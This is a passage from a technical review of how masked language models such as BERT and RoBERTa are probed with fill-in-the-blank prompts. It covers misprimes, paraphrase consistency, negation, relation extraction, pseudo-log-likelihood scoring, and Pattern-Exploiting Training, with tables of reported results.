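| T-REx, many-to-many | 2,774 | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Google-RE, birthplaces | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| ConceptNet | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |
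| SQuAD | 51 | 33.3 | not tested | 68.6 | 60.8 |

Kassner and Schütze say the drop from the most tempting words is over 60 percent in most cases. That holds for five of their eight groups of facts (the table leaves out two small ones), but the three T-REx groups, which make up most of the test, are all slightly or well below 60 percent. The average drop, weighted by the number of facts, is about 60 points for the most tempting words and about 23 for a random word. Any odd opening would do about as much damage as the random word, so the content of the misleading word accounts for well over half of the effect.

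Even when 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know." and "What a surprise." separate the misprime from the question (last column), BERT-large still misses most of the birthplaces it got right without the misprime.

Kassner and Schütze assume that a person would ignore the misprime. That seems right for a quiz, but BERT is trained to restore text, and texts often repeat their own words. After "Kiev?", a sentence about where someone was born may well continue with "Kiev". BERT puts almost all of its probability on that word for Anatoly Alexine, whom it had correctly placed in Moscow without the misprime. Repeating words from the context helps when the preceding text contains the right answer, as with the retrieved passages in the study by Cao and colleagues. The experiment therefore shows that a single word from the context can outweigh the fact about Alexine, not that BERT lacks that fact.

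Misprimes can also look natural. BERT completes "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of [MASK]" with "Antioch" instead of the correct answer, "Jerusalem".

### The same question in other words

The single rewordings in earlier studies, such as the one about DirectX, show that an answer can depend on phrasing but not how often it does. To measure this, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, a collection of 328 patterns for 38 of the T-REx relations, with two to 20 patterns for each, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They started from LAMA's pattern for each relation and added the LPAQA prompts that were correct paraphrases. They then extracted further patterns by hand from Wikipedia sentences containing both the subject and the object of a fact, and wrote some of their own. Two other experts corrected the list. Finally,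 graduate students agreed that the patterns were paraphrases in 95.5 percent of the 156 cases they judged.

Let a relation have n patterns and a set D of facts. Each fact then gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs of patterns, and the consistency of the model on that relation is

C = (pairs with the same top answer, added up over all facts) / (|D| · n(n − 1)/2)

Elazar and colleagues tested consistency across paraphrases on 31 relations with one correct object per subject. The model chooses only among the objects that occur in the relation, which makes agreement easier. For the Nissan Livina Geniss, a car, BERT-large answered "Nissan" to "is produced by", but "Renault" to "is created by" and "created by". One of the three pairs of answers agrees, so this fact would score 33 percent for consistency on those patterns. For Yahoo! Messenger, the model gave the same wrong answer, "Microsoft", three times, which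 counts as fully consistent.

BERT-large had the highest average consistency of the seven models, at 61.1 percent, and RoBERTa-large's was 56.3 percent. BERT-large's consistency ranged from 92 percent for the relation "capital of" to 44 percent for "owned by". Even when two patterns shared vocabulary and grammatical structure and differed only in details such as tense or word order, BERT-large gave different answers about a fifth of the time.

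ParaRel also provides figures for the earlier question of how many sentences a model must complete correctly before it counts as knowing a fact. BERT-large got 48.1 percent of the facts right with LAMA's pattern, 65.7 percent with at least one pattern and 29.5 percent with every pattern. The estimate is more than twice as high under the most lenient definition as under the strictest, though some of the facts the model got right with only one pattern must be lucky guesses.

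A program that always names the most common object is 100 percent consistent but only 23.1 percent accurate. Kissling and colleagues tested whether agreement between wordings is a sign of a right answer. They asked each BEAR question in five wordings and used the share of wordings that gave the chosen answer as a measure of confidence. They evaluated this measure with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and always stating a confidence of 50 percent gives 0.25. BERT-large scored 0.31, so agreement between its answers was a worse measure of confidence than a constant 50 percent.

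### Training for consistency

Elazar and colleagues then trained BERT-base to give similar predictions for all patterns of a relation. Let Qₖ be the model's probabilities for the possible answers when it gets pattern k. They minimized

L = λ · Σ [KL(Qₖ ‖ Qₗ) + KL(Qₗ ‖ Qₖ)] + L_MLM, with the sum running over all pairs of patterns k < l

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. L_MLM is the usual loss for predicting the masked word, computed here on sentences made from the same patterns. λ sets the balance between the two terms. They trained on only three relations and tested on 25 others.

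| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right with every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| Trained with both losses | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| Trained without the consistency loss | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Trained without the masked-word loss | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |

The 5.8-point gain carried over to new relations, which suggests that the model learned something general. Nearly half of the gain also appeared without the consistency loss, so practising on short factual sentences helped by itself. Without the masked-word loss, consistency rose to 80.8 percent but accuracy collapsed. The model could satisfy the consistency loss by giving the same answer for every subject. The version trained with both losses did no better than ordinary BERT on paraphrased reading-comprehension questions.

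### When a failed blank hides an ability

Filling a blank with the wrong word doesn't prove that a model can't handle negation. Kassner and Schütze tested whether BERT's architecture could learn negation, using an artificial language with 200 subjects and 20 adjectives in opposite pairs, with sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". They trained BERT-base from scratch to fill blanks in this text, which had equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. For 30 percent of the subjects, they left out either the positive or the negative sentences.

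The model filled about 90 percent of the blanks correctly in sentences it had been trained on, but only 20 percent in those left out (an appendix gives the second figure as about 50 percent, no better than guessing). When trained to label whole sentences as true or false, it got 100 percent of the unseen sentences right. In this experiment, the network could learn a distinction that filling blanks didn't teach it. This doesn't show that the released BERT already has that ability, because the labelled examples taught the model the distinction, and the rule in this tiny language is very simple.

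In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) used eight reasoning tasks to separate the abilities a model gains in pretraining from those it gains in later training. They queried the unchanged model wherever the task allowed. They also trained it on between 62 and 4,000 examples and plotted its accuracy as a learning curve, reasoning that a model that already has the ability should need few examples. Their controls included removing nearly all the language from the question and training a small network that had only fixed word vectors and no pretraining on filling in blanks.

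In one task, a model fills in whether a 21-year-old is "younger" or "older" than a 35-year-old. RoBERTa-large got 98 percent right with no training on the task. For the blank-filling tasks, the researchers trained only the word-prediction head. With only "24 [MASK] 55" as input and the nonsense words "ya" and "blah" as possible answers, RoBERTa-large stayed at about 50 percent even after this training, so its accuracy depended on the sentence. A version of BERT-large pretrained by masking whole words rose from 70 percent to 100 with training on the full sentences. It learned almost as well from the numbers and nonsense words, which suggests that much of its success came from the training examples. The standard BERT-large never got above 57 percent.

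Their negation task puts the blank where the negation goes. In "It was [MASK] hot, it was really cold", the model is given "not" and "really", and the correct answer is "not". When the two adjectives are synonyms, the correct answer is "really". This design avoids having thousands of acceptable answers, and chance accuracy is 50 percent.

| Model | No training | Best result with training |
|---|---|---|
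| RoBERTa-large | 75 | 91 |
| BERT-large | 51 | 82 |
| Word vectors only | 47 | 80 |

The training examples probably taught BERT-large most of the ability behind its 82 percent score, since the word vectors alone reached 80 percent. RoBERTa-large's 75 percent without training is better evidence of an ability the model already had, and it agrees with the result of Kletz and colleagues.

Talmor and colleagues argue that a model that succeeds without training has the skill, while failure may only reflect an unsuitable sentence. *Life after BERT* (2022), a later study using the same tasks, makes the same point about failure. The claim about success is too generous, because Talmor and colleagues chose the wording that gave the best average result across their models, and because RoBERTa-large's skill with ages was narrow. The model also did fairly well with birth years, at 76 percent. But when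 Talmor and colleagues put numbers like 20 and 30 into the sentence about birth years, accuracy fell to 12 percent, because the model still compared them as if they were ages.

Evidence from inside the models gives more support to the argument that a model can fill a blank wrongly even when it has registered the negation. *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (2024) kept BERT and RoBERTa fixed and trained classifiers to detect "not" from the vector of another word in the sentence. The classifiers succeeded far more often than chance, so information about the negation does reach other words. It may still have little influence on the word predicted for the blank. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found a clearer case in left-to-right models with seven and eight billion parameters. These models often answered negated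 questions wrongly although some of their components processed the negation correctly. Accuracy improved greatly when the researchers disabled certain late-layer attention modules that promoted simple shortcuts.

### Extra training and newer models

Rezaei and Blanco tried to teach masked models about negation without labelled data. In their more successful method, the model sees two sentences and predicts whether the second really follows the first. In half the cases, a program has added or removed a negation. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" is followed by "It displayed some images". After this training, BERT-large produced the word that the negation rules out in 5.7 percent of the negated T-REx sentences, down from 24.9 percent, and RoBERTa-large did so in 0.4 percent, down from 14.3 percent. Both models kept nearly all of their accuracy on ordinary sentences.

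Rezaei and Blanco caution that a model that answered at random after "not" would also score well. When they also trained RoBERTa-large on a second task, its error rate on negated sentences was 0.8 percent, but its accuracy on ordinary T-REx sentences fell from 15.5 to 3.7 percent. The error rate was low partly because the model had become worse at producing the facts at all.

CondaQA, a set of reading questions that depend on negation, is harder to pass by accident because it has several versions of each passage, some with a different meaning. Rezaei and Blanco fine-tuned the models on it, and the better method raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 64.9 to 68.0 percent. The share of questions it answered correctly for every version of the passage rose from 29.6 to 34.0 percent. The improvement is real but much smaller than the one on the blanks.

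Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, used a related task, predicting whether the next sentence will contain a negation. Words with negative prefixes or suffixes, such as "uncomfortable", helped more than "not" did, and raised BERT-large's score on CondaQA from 46.8 to 50.1 percent. In the same study, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large scored above 99 percent on some entailment tests about negation when fine-tuned directly on the tests' own training sets. As with Kassner and Schütze's artificial language, labelled examples can teach a narrow pattern almost perfectly without making the model reliable on more varied text.

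Both studies used BERT and RoBERTa, so they don't show whether ModernBERT handles a negated blank any better. On paraphrase, indirect evidence suggests a small improvement. In the five-wordings test by Kissling and colleagues, ModernBERT-large had a Brier score of 0.24, against 0.25 for RoBERTa-large and 0.31 for BERT-large. Agreement between its answers was therefore a slightly better sign that they were right than it was for the other two models, but hardly better than always stating 50 percent. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) translated ParaRel into 45 languages and found that multilingual masked models were considerably less consistent in those languages than in English, where two of them roughly matched BERT.

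Recent generative models, which are far larger than BERT, also make the mistake that Kassner and Schütze found in it. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked open and commercial models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37 to 71 percent of the answers were the same as the model gave to the positive question, here "Madrid".

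## Extracting relations from documents, and answers longer than one word

The tests so far require a masked model to recall facts from its training text, whereas relation extraction means finding facts stated in a given document. From the sentence "The Warriors drafted Steph Curry", for example, a program should return the triple Stephen Curry, drafted-by, Warriors. A masked model might manage this even for a fact that was not in its training text, because it only has to read the sentence and fill in the blank with the right word. But documents contain many names, like "New York", that span several tokens, and LAMA left such answers out.

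### Putting the text in front of the blank

Goswami, Bhat and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Relation Extraction from Language Models using Constrained Cloze Completion*, built a system called RE-Flex around RoBERTa-large, without changing the model's weights. They wrote one cloze prompt per relation and put the text in front of it: "The Warriors drafted Steph Curry. Stephen Curry was drafted by [MASK]." The system then takes three steps:

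1. It decides whether the text expresses the relation at all. For each word of the prompt, it finds the most closely associated word in the text and averages the strengths of these associations. If the average is unusually low for the relation, the system returns no answer.
2. It takes RoBERTa's 16 most probable words for the blank and passes their probability on to the words of the text. A text word c gets the score z(c) = Σ p(v) · D(c, v), with the sum running over the 16 words v. D(c, v) is larger the more similar the model's vectors for c and v are.
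3. It picks the text word with the highest score. If a separate program for recognizing names finds that this word belongs to a longer name, the system returns the whole name.

The third step avoids the one-token limit because the full name is already in the text. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the expected answer. The last column gives results for a BERT-large model that Goswami and colleagues trained on SQuAD's question-answer pairs to mark the answer in a text.

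| Test | Prompt alone | Text and prompt | RE-Flex | BERT-large trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 22.9 | 43.2 | 56.0 | 42.2 |
| Google-RE | 5.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 52.9 |
| ZSRE | 14.1 | 27.7 | 43.7 | 66.5 |
| TACRED | 9.0 | 25.6 | 49.4 | 56.9 |

On Google-RE, adding the text to the prompt raised accuracy from 5.6 to 75.6 percent, so nearly all of the higher score depends on the text. Limiting answers to words in the text added another 12 percentage points.

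RE-Flex beat the trained BERT on T-REx and Google-RE, but these two tests suit it unusually well because the text always contains the answer and the answer is always one token. The trained model can mark a stretch of any length, and it gets no credit under exact match if it marks even one extra word. With partial credit, the trained model scored 52.0 and 76.5 percent. ZSRE and TACRED are more realistic, because some of their texts don't contain an answer and some answers are longer. The trained model did better on both, and a BERT trained on ZSRE's own examples reached 82.0 percent. RE-Flex did best on relations that people tend to state in a few standard words, such as cause of death.

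Removing the first step hurts RE-Flex on the realistic tests; on TACRED, its score fell from 49.4 to 39.1 percent. Goswami and colleagues set the step's cutoff using labelled development data, so RE-Flex is not strictly zero-shot.

### Filling several blanks

Without a text to copy from, the model has to produce the whole name itself. Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *X-FACTR*, tested this with facts from 46 relations in 23 languages. Of the 45,684 English facts, 59 percent have an answer of more than one token. The prompt contains a row of masks, and the researchers compared three ways of filling it. They illustrate these with "Barack Obama is a [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] by profession":

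- The model fills all the masks at once, so no prediction takes the others into account. The result is "United of president".
- It fills them from left to right and uses each new word in predicting the next, which gives "United State President".
- It starts with the mask where its best guess is most probable and then chooses the next mask in the same way. This gives "minister of cabinet", with "cabinet" filled in first.

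Afterwards the program can go back, mask one of the new tokens again and let the model revise it, until nothing changes.

Using the correct number of masks would reveal the answer's length, so for English, Jiang and colleagues tried one to five masks and kept the answer with the highest sum of log probabilities. The table shows multilingual BERT's accuracy on the English facts, in percent. The method in the last row also recomputes all the probabilities whenever a token changes, and keeps several partial answers as candidates.

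| Method | All facts | One-token answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 13.6 | 22.4 | 5.6 |
| Left to right | 13.5 | 20.4 | 6.6 |
| Most probable first | 13.6 | 19.5 | 7.4 |
| Most probable first, most elaborate version | 10.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |

The elaborate version doubled the accuracy on longer answers. For the capital of India, it produced "New Delhi", where filling all the masks at once had given "Rajasthan". But it lost more than half of the one-token answers, because a longer phrase often fits the sentence better than the right answer. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in", the model's best single token is "Spanish", but the elaborate version produces "his own words".

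Telling the model how many masks to use raised accuracy by 75 percent on average across languages, but accuracy in English stayed below 20 percent. Even with the number of masks given, 22 percent of the English answers repeated part of the subject, as in "Malin Reuterwall plays with the Reuterwall team".

Jiang and colleagues also tested the English BERT-base. When it filled all the masks at once, it got 31.2 percent of the facts with one-token answers right, almost the same as its LAMA score, but only 5.9 percent of those with longer answers. LAMA's single-token rule therefore leaves out the facts on which BERT does worst. The 5.9 percent is not a good estimate of what BERT has learned about these facts, since multilingual BERT's gains show that the score depends heavily on how the program fills the masks.

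### Scoring a complete name

If there is a list of possible answers, the model can score a complete sentence for each candidate, as in the BEAR test, instead of producing a name. The usual score is the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL), which Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, define for a sentence W as

PLL(W) = Σ log p(wₜ | W without wₜ), with the sum running over all tokens wₜ of W

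Each term requires a separate copy of the sentence with a different token masked. Salazar and colleagues used PLL to choose among a speech-recognition system's candidate transcriptions. With RoBERTa-large, this cut the word error rate on clear recordings from 7.26 to 5.05 percent, slightly better than the 5.30 percent they got with a GPT-2 model of similar size.

PLL adds up the log probability of each token given all the others, so it differs from the log probability of the sentence. In an example from Salazar and colleagues, GPT-2 reads "San Francisco" from left to right and gives "San" a log probability of −7.75 and "Francisco" after "San" −0.94, for a total of −8.69. RoBERTa-large gives "San" −0.006 when it can see "Francisco", and the total is −1.01. Salazar and colleagues count this as a strength, because a well-formed phrase isn't penalized for being rare. It is a weakness when the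 task is to pick the correct name, because "Francisco" makes "San" almost certain whether or not the sentence is true.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a wrong answer. Suppose the candidates for "Mira was born in" are Paris, which is one token, and a made-up town called Zelborg, which the tokenizer splits into "Ze", "lb" and "org". Assume the other words score the same in both cases. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.05, so its score is log 0.05 = −3.00. The model can easily predict each piece of "Zelborg" from the other two, so it gives each piece a probability of 0.9, and the score is 3 · log 0.9 = −0.32. Zelborg gets the higher score even though nothing in the sentence points to it.

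Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, propose masking the later pieces of a word together with the piece the model is predicting. The model now has to predict "Ze" from the sentence alone, and might give it a probability of 0.001. It might give "lb" 0.3 after "Ze", and "org" 0.6 after both. The score falls to −6.91 − 1.20 − 0.51 = −8.62, so Paris scores higher.

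Kauf and Ivanova found the problem in real sentences too. BERT splits "souvenir" into three pieces and gives it far too high a score. In their main set of sentences, where BERT splits about a fifth of the words, longer sentences tended to get higher PLLs, although a longer sentence should on average be less probable. With their correction, longer sentences tended to get lower PLLs. The correction made little difference on BLiMP, a grammar test in which the model chooses between two nearly identical sentences, raising RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 86.5 to 87.5 percent.

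The correction works within words, so it doesn't help with "San Francisco", where "Francisco" is a separate word and stays visible. To handle names like this, a program would also have to mask the rest of the name.

### Querying documents with BERT

Capshaw and Blomqvist (2023), in *Towards Tailored Knowledge Base Modeling using Masked Language Models*, used PLL to search documents. They wanted an expert to be able to query a collection of texts like a database by writing a sentence such as "?x is in the country of ?y." They tested BERT-large, without fine-tuning, on DocRED, a set of documents in which people have marked names and the relations between them. One document describes Skai TV, a Greek television channel, and the correct output includes one triple for Skai TV having its headquarters in Piraeus and another for Piraeus being in Greece. Finding many of the facts in DocRED requires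 combining information from several sentences.

A system for the usual DocRED task returns all the relations in a document. Capshaw and Blomqvist changed the task so that each relation is a separate query with a ranked list of answers:

1. The program collects all the names marked in the document.
2. It puts every possible pair of names into the prompt, which produces statements such as "Skai TV is in the country of Greece" and many false or absurd ones.
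3. BERT scores every statement by PLL, and the program ranks them.
4. For automatic extraction, the program keeps the statements above a threshold, which the researchers set for each relation on DocRED's training documents. For use by an expert, they instead check whether the first few statements include a correct one.

This scheme handles names of any length, but it takes a lot of computation. Twenty names form 380 ordered pairs. If each statement has twelve tokens, BERT has to process about 4,600 masked copies for a single relation, and DocRED has 96 relations.

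Automatic extraction failed. For "country", the most frequent relation, the program returned 766 correct statements and 3,879 wrong ones, and missed 2,921. Its precision was 16 percent, its recall 21 percent and its F1 18 percent. The paper prints half this F1 value, apparently because it leaves out the factor of 2 in the formula. For "performer", which links a work to an artist, the program returned 57 correct statements and 12,727 wrong ones.

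The ranked lists were more useful. The table shows how often the first statement was correct and how often at least one of the first five was. In the restricted version, the program considered only names of a suitable type, such as dates for "date of birth". Capshaw and Blomqvist derived these types from the training documents.

| Relation | First correct | One of five correct | First correct, restricted | One of five correct, restricted |
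|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 30.3 | 59.3 | 38.7 | 73.1 |
| Citizenship | 17.6 | 42.0 | 37.1 | 71.0 |
| Cast member | 11.2 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 67.2 |
| Date of birth | 2.1 | 10.4 | 26.2 | 61.8 |
| Has part | 0.0 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 15.3 |

It is hard to tell how much of the restricted scores is due to BERT, because Capshaw and Blomqvist don't report how well a random ranking of the remaining pairs would do. If a document mentions one person and four dates, for example, any ranking will put the date of birth in the top five.

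The prompt's wording also mattered here. Four people each wrote a prompt for the relation "country", and the share of correct first answers ranged from 7.0 to 35.8 percent. For "has part", the simplest prompt, "?y is part of ?x", got 8.5 percent, and none of the others got more than 2.1 percent.

Some of the errors come from the bias towards long names. BERT gave a high score to "École nationale supérieure des Beaux - Arts was born in Paris". Each of the nine tokens in the school's name got a probability close to 1, because the rest of the name was visible. "Was" got 0.159 and "born" only 0.005, and BERT's top prediction in place of "born" was "founded". The paper defines PLL as a sum, but its worked examples divide by the number of tokens, which makes the problem worse. The average over all 14 tokens is −0.54, well above −1.08, the strictest threshold for any of the ten most common relations.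 The average over only the five tokens after the name would have been about −1.5, so including the easily predicted name tokens hid BERT's evidence that the sentence was wrong.

The experiment has a more basic problem as a test of reading. Capshaw and Blomqvist want the facts to come from the documents and not from BERT's memory, but in the procedure they describe, the document supplies only the names, and BERT scores each statement without the surrounding text. "Skai TV is in the country of Greece" would get the same score even if the article said the channel was Cypriot. The scores therefore reflect what BERT learned in pretraining, applied to a short list of names. Capshaw and Blomqvist acknowledge that background knowledge may bias the results, and suggest training BERT further on each document. RE-Flex, which puts the text into the model's input, gives much better evidence that a masked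 model can extract a fact by reading.

### Deciding how many answers to keep

Many relations have several correct answers, so a program has to decide how many of the model's ranked answers to keep. *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models* (Singhania and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of choosing them, using seven relations from LAMA, such as the countries that border a country and the instruments a musician plays. BERT ranked the words for a single blank without any text to read from. The study used 100 subjects per relation to tune the settings.

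| Which words the program keeps | F1 |
|---|---|
| A fixed number from the top of the list | 49.5 |
| All words above a probability threshold | 47.4 |
| As many as BERT gives when asked for the number | 35.1 |
| The top words, up to a limit on their total probability | 34.4 |
| The words that BERT confirms when asked about each | 8.0 |
| Best possible cutoff for each list | 61.3 |

According to the paper's abstract, the 49.5 percent came from a learned threshold for each relation, but in its results that score came from keeping a fixed number of words. The learned threshold reached 51.3 percent with a different set of prompts.

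Prompting BERT to make the choice worked badly. Given "Italy borders a total of [MASK] countries", it nearly always predicted a number above ten, although the true numbers averaged between one and ten. Given "Italy and France share a border? Answer: [MASK]", it gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" for almost any pair of countries. One of the two words may be more common in that position, as with "great" and "terrible".

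Even the best possible cutoff gives only 61.3 percent, because about 28 percent of the correct answers were missing from BERT's lists and another 27 percent ranked too low. Names longer than one token can't appear in the lists at all. Performance also varied widely by relation. With a fixed number of words, F1 was about 80 percent for countries' official languages, but only 27 percent for people's occupations, where BERT mostly named common professions, and 23 percent for the neighbours of states within countries, many of which are little known. P@1 overstates the quality of the lists. For bordering countries, BERT's first word was correct 85 percent of the time with the best prompt, but the best attainable F1 was 73 percent.

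### Zero-shot extraction in 2025 and 2026

Most recent extraction systems built on BERT-like models compare vectors instead of predicting words. One network turns a sentence and the two names in it into a vector, and the same network or a second one turns a written description of each relation into a vector. The system then chooses the relation whose vector is closest to the sentence's. *A Study on Building Efficient Zero-Shot Relation Extraction Models* (Thomas, Corro and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten systems, most of this kind. "Zero-shot" has a weaker meaning here than in the rest of the literature on cloze prompts, because these systems have trained on labelled examples of other relations, though not of the relations in the test.

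On FewRel, a standard test, published F1 scores for choosing among five new relations range from 78 to 97 percent, but every sentence in the test expresses one of the five. In a newspaper archive, most sentences would express none of them, and Thomas and colleagues found that no existing system performs well when it must reject irrelevant sentences. The first step of RE-Flex is meant to filter out such sentences.

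The system that did best in their comparison, AlignRE, originally used the cloze prompt "The relation between [MASK] E1 and [MASK] E2 is [MASK]", where E1 and E2 stand for the two names. It represented the relation by the vectors at the three masks, without turning them into words. Thomas and colleagues removed the prompt because it forces the system to process a sentence again for every pair of names. Without it, the system can process an archive once, store the vectors and reuse them for any later query. Thomas and colleagues left generative models out of the comparison because such models also have to process the text again for each query.

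*GLiDRE* (2025) compares a small encoder with generative models on a revised version of DocRED. Mistral Large, a generative model with 123 billion parameters, scored only about 18.5 percent without examples, and the paper concludes that a small encoder can rival models of that size. The encoder also needs far less hardware, since Mistral Large requires at least four graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but a smaller generative model, also from Mistral, produced the encoder's training data. Both score far below systems trained on labelled documents, for which *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) gives F1 scores of 78 and 80 percent. The generative models in the GLiDRE comparison date from early 2025 at the latest, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger ones of late 2026.

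## Classifying reviews, news and sentence pairs with hand-written blanks

The length of an answer matters less in classification, because the experimenter chooses the words that can fill the blank. The main experiment of this kind is in the paper where Schick and Schütze introduced patterns and verbalizers. They wrote several patterns for each of four English tests and measured how well RoBERTa-large classified texts without fine-tuning. They then used the same patterns in Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET), which trains the model on a few labelled examples. PET's scores are much higher, but they measure the model's performance after this training.

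### The patterns and label words

| Test | Task | Patterns | Label words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Guess how many stars, from one to five, a reviewer gave | "It was [MASK]." or "Just [MASK]!" before the review; "All in all, it was [MASK]." or "In summary, the restaurant was [MASK]." after it | terrible, bad, okay, good, great |
| AG's News | Sort news items into four topics | "[MASK] News:" before the item; "([MASK])" between headline and text, or at the end; and others | World, Sports, Business, Tech |
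| Yahoo | Sort questions, each with an answer, into ten topics | As for AG's News, with "Question" in place of "News" | Society, Science, Health, Education, Computer, Sports, Business, Entertainment, Relationship, Politics |
| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | First sentence, question mark, [MASK], comma, second sentence; with or without quotation marks around the sentences | Yes, No, Maybe; or Right, Wrong, Maybe |

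For MNLI, "Yes" and "Right" stand for entailment, "No" and "Wrong" for contradiction, and "Maybe" for neither. The two patterns and two sets of label words make four combinations. Some of the news patterns contain no instruction, only a blank in brackets where a newspaper might print the name of a section.

### Scores without training

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the unchanged RoBERTa-large. "Average" is the mean accuracy over all patterns for a test, and "best" is the accuracy of the pattern that scored highest on the test set.

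| Test | Chance | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 20 | 33.8 | 40.8 |
| AG's News | 25 | 69.5 | 79.4 |
| Yahoo | 10 | 44.0 | 56.4 |
| MNLI | 33 | 39.1 | 43.8 |

The model classifies topics well, as one would expect, since a word like "Sports" often appears near words about matches and players. On entailment, which depends on how two sentences relate, the average pattern beats guessing by only about six points.

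The Yelp score looks low partly because accuracy counts a five-star guess for a four-star review as just as wrong as a one-star guess. *Don't Prompt, Search! Mining-based Zero-Shot Learning with Language Models* (van de Kar, Xia and colleagues, 2022) reports 83.1 percent accuracy for the smaller RoBERTa-base on a version of the Yelp test with only positive and negative labels, using several label words per class. So RoBERTa can usually tell praise from complaint, and most of its trouble seems to be with the finer grades. Some of that trouble may come from the label words, since a model can favour "good" over "great" regardless of the review, a bias that can be partly corrected.

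### Two answers to the question of how good the model is

The best pattern beats the average one by 5 to 12 points. On MNLI, using the best pattern instead of an average one nearly doubles the model's margin over chance. Schick and Schütze found the best patterns by looking at the test answers, and they point out that there is no other way to tell which patterns work.

Luck probably added little to the best scores, because the test sets contain thousands of texts and there were only a handful of patterns. The best pattern's score of 79.4 percent on AG's News is therefore close to its true accuracy, and is a reasonable estimate of what RoBERTa can do when somebody words the task well. But a person who has only unlabelled news items doesn't know which pattern is best, and can expect 69.5 percent from one picked at random.

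This gap can also distort comparisons between models. If researchers tried more patterns with one model than with the other, that model's higher "zero-shot accuracy" may come only from the extra attempts.

### How PET uses all the patterns

PET avoids the choice by using every pattern. It has three steps:

1. For each pattern, the program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on the labelled examples, keeping the blank. A small part of the training loss still comes from ordinary masked-word prediction, to keep the model from forgetting how to model language.
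2. The trained models together label a large collection of unlabelled texts. For each text, the program averages the models' scores for each label and turns the averages into probabilities. A model counts for more if its pattern classified the labelled examples well before training.
3. The program trains a final classifier on these texts to reproduce the probabilities. This classifier has an ordinary classification head and doesn't use a blank.

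The PET score that Schick and Schütze report therefore comes from a model that never fills in a label word. Patterns and label words only help produce that model's training data.

In plain PET, the models for different patterns can't learn from each other, so a bad pattern contributes bad labels. Schick and Schütze's iterative version, iPET, repeats the first two steps over several generations. For each new model, a random quarter of the other models from the previous generation label texts. iPET adds the texts they label most confidently to the training set, keeping the balance between labels. The training set grows fivefold each generation until it exceeds 1,000 texts.

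iPET can even start without any labelled examples. The untrained models then supply the first labels. For each label, the program takes the 100 texts for which they give that label the highest score and samples from these, so that the first generation trains on ten texts in all. The following generations train on 50, 250 and 1,250.

### What training adds

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Ordinary training" means RoBERTa-large with a new classification head, trained on the labelled examples alone.

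| Labelled examples | Method | Yelp | AG's News | Yahoo | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged model, average pattern | 33.8 | 69.5 | 44.0 | 39.1 |
| 0 | iPET | 56.7 | 87.5 | 70.7 | 53.6 |
| 10 | Ordinary training | 21.1 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 34.2 |
| 10 | PET | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| 100 | Ordinary training | 53.0 | 86.0 | 62.9 | 47.9 |
| 100 | PET | 61.9 | 88.3 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary training | 63.0 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
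| 1,000 | PET | 64.8 | 86.9 | 72.7 | 85.3 |

Only the first row measures the model as released. The other rows, including iPET with no labels, measure models whose weights have changed. This is easy to miss because Schick's code page for the method, *Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET)*, lists both 33.8 and 56.7 percent on Yelp as results with zero examples.

iPET without labels still tells us something about the original model. Nobody gives it any right answers, so what it learns about the labels has to come from the untrained models' guesses and from regularities in the unlabelled texts. The untrained models' most confident guesses must have been right often enough to train on. But the texts were more convenient than a real archive would be. Schick and Schütze took them from each test's own training data, 10,000 per label, and removed the labels. Every text therefore belonged to one of the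 categories, and all the categories were equally common, which nobody could arrange for an archive without labelling it.

With ten labelled examples, ordinary training is at or barely above chance on all four tests, while PET is far above chance on three. The advantage comes mainly from reusing the word-prediction head instead of training a new classification head. PET also uses thousands of unlabelled texts, but these don't explain the advantage. After the first step, before PET uses them, even the worst single pattern reached 39.6 percent on Yelp, 82.1 on AG's News, 50.2 on Yahoo and 36.4 on MNLI.

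With 100 examples, PET averages 74.7 percent, nearly double the unchanged model's average, while ordinary training on the same examples reaches only 47.9. By 1,000 examples, PET's advantage over ordinary training has disappeared on AG's News and shrunk to about two points on Yelp and Yahoo, but it is still 12 points on MNLI. That is surprising given how badly the unchanged model does on MNLI, and it shows that a low score without training is a poor guide to how quickly a model will learn a task.

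On MNLI, iPET surprisingly does better with no labels (53.6 percent) than with ten (43.2 percent). Ten labeled sentence pairs may be too few to represent the task, and training on them first may mislead the models. The version without labels starts instead with the pairs on which the untrained models were most confident.

The choice of pattern still matters after training. With ten examples, the best pattern for Yelp scored 52.4 percent, almost 13 points more than the worst, and the gap on Yahoo was just as large. Combining all the patterns gave 51.7 percent on Yelp, nearly as much as the best one, and the final classifier reached 52.9. PET also matched or beat the best single pattern on the other three tests, without anyone having to know which pattern was best.

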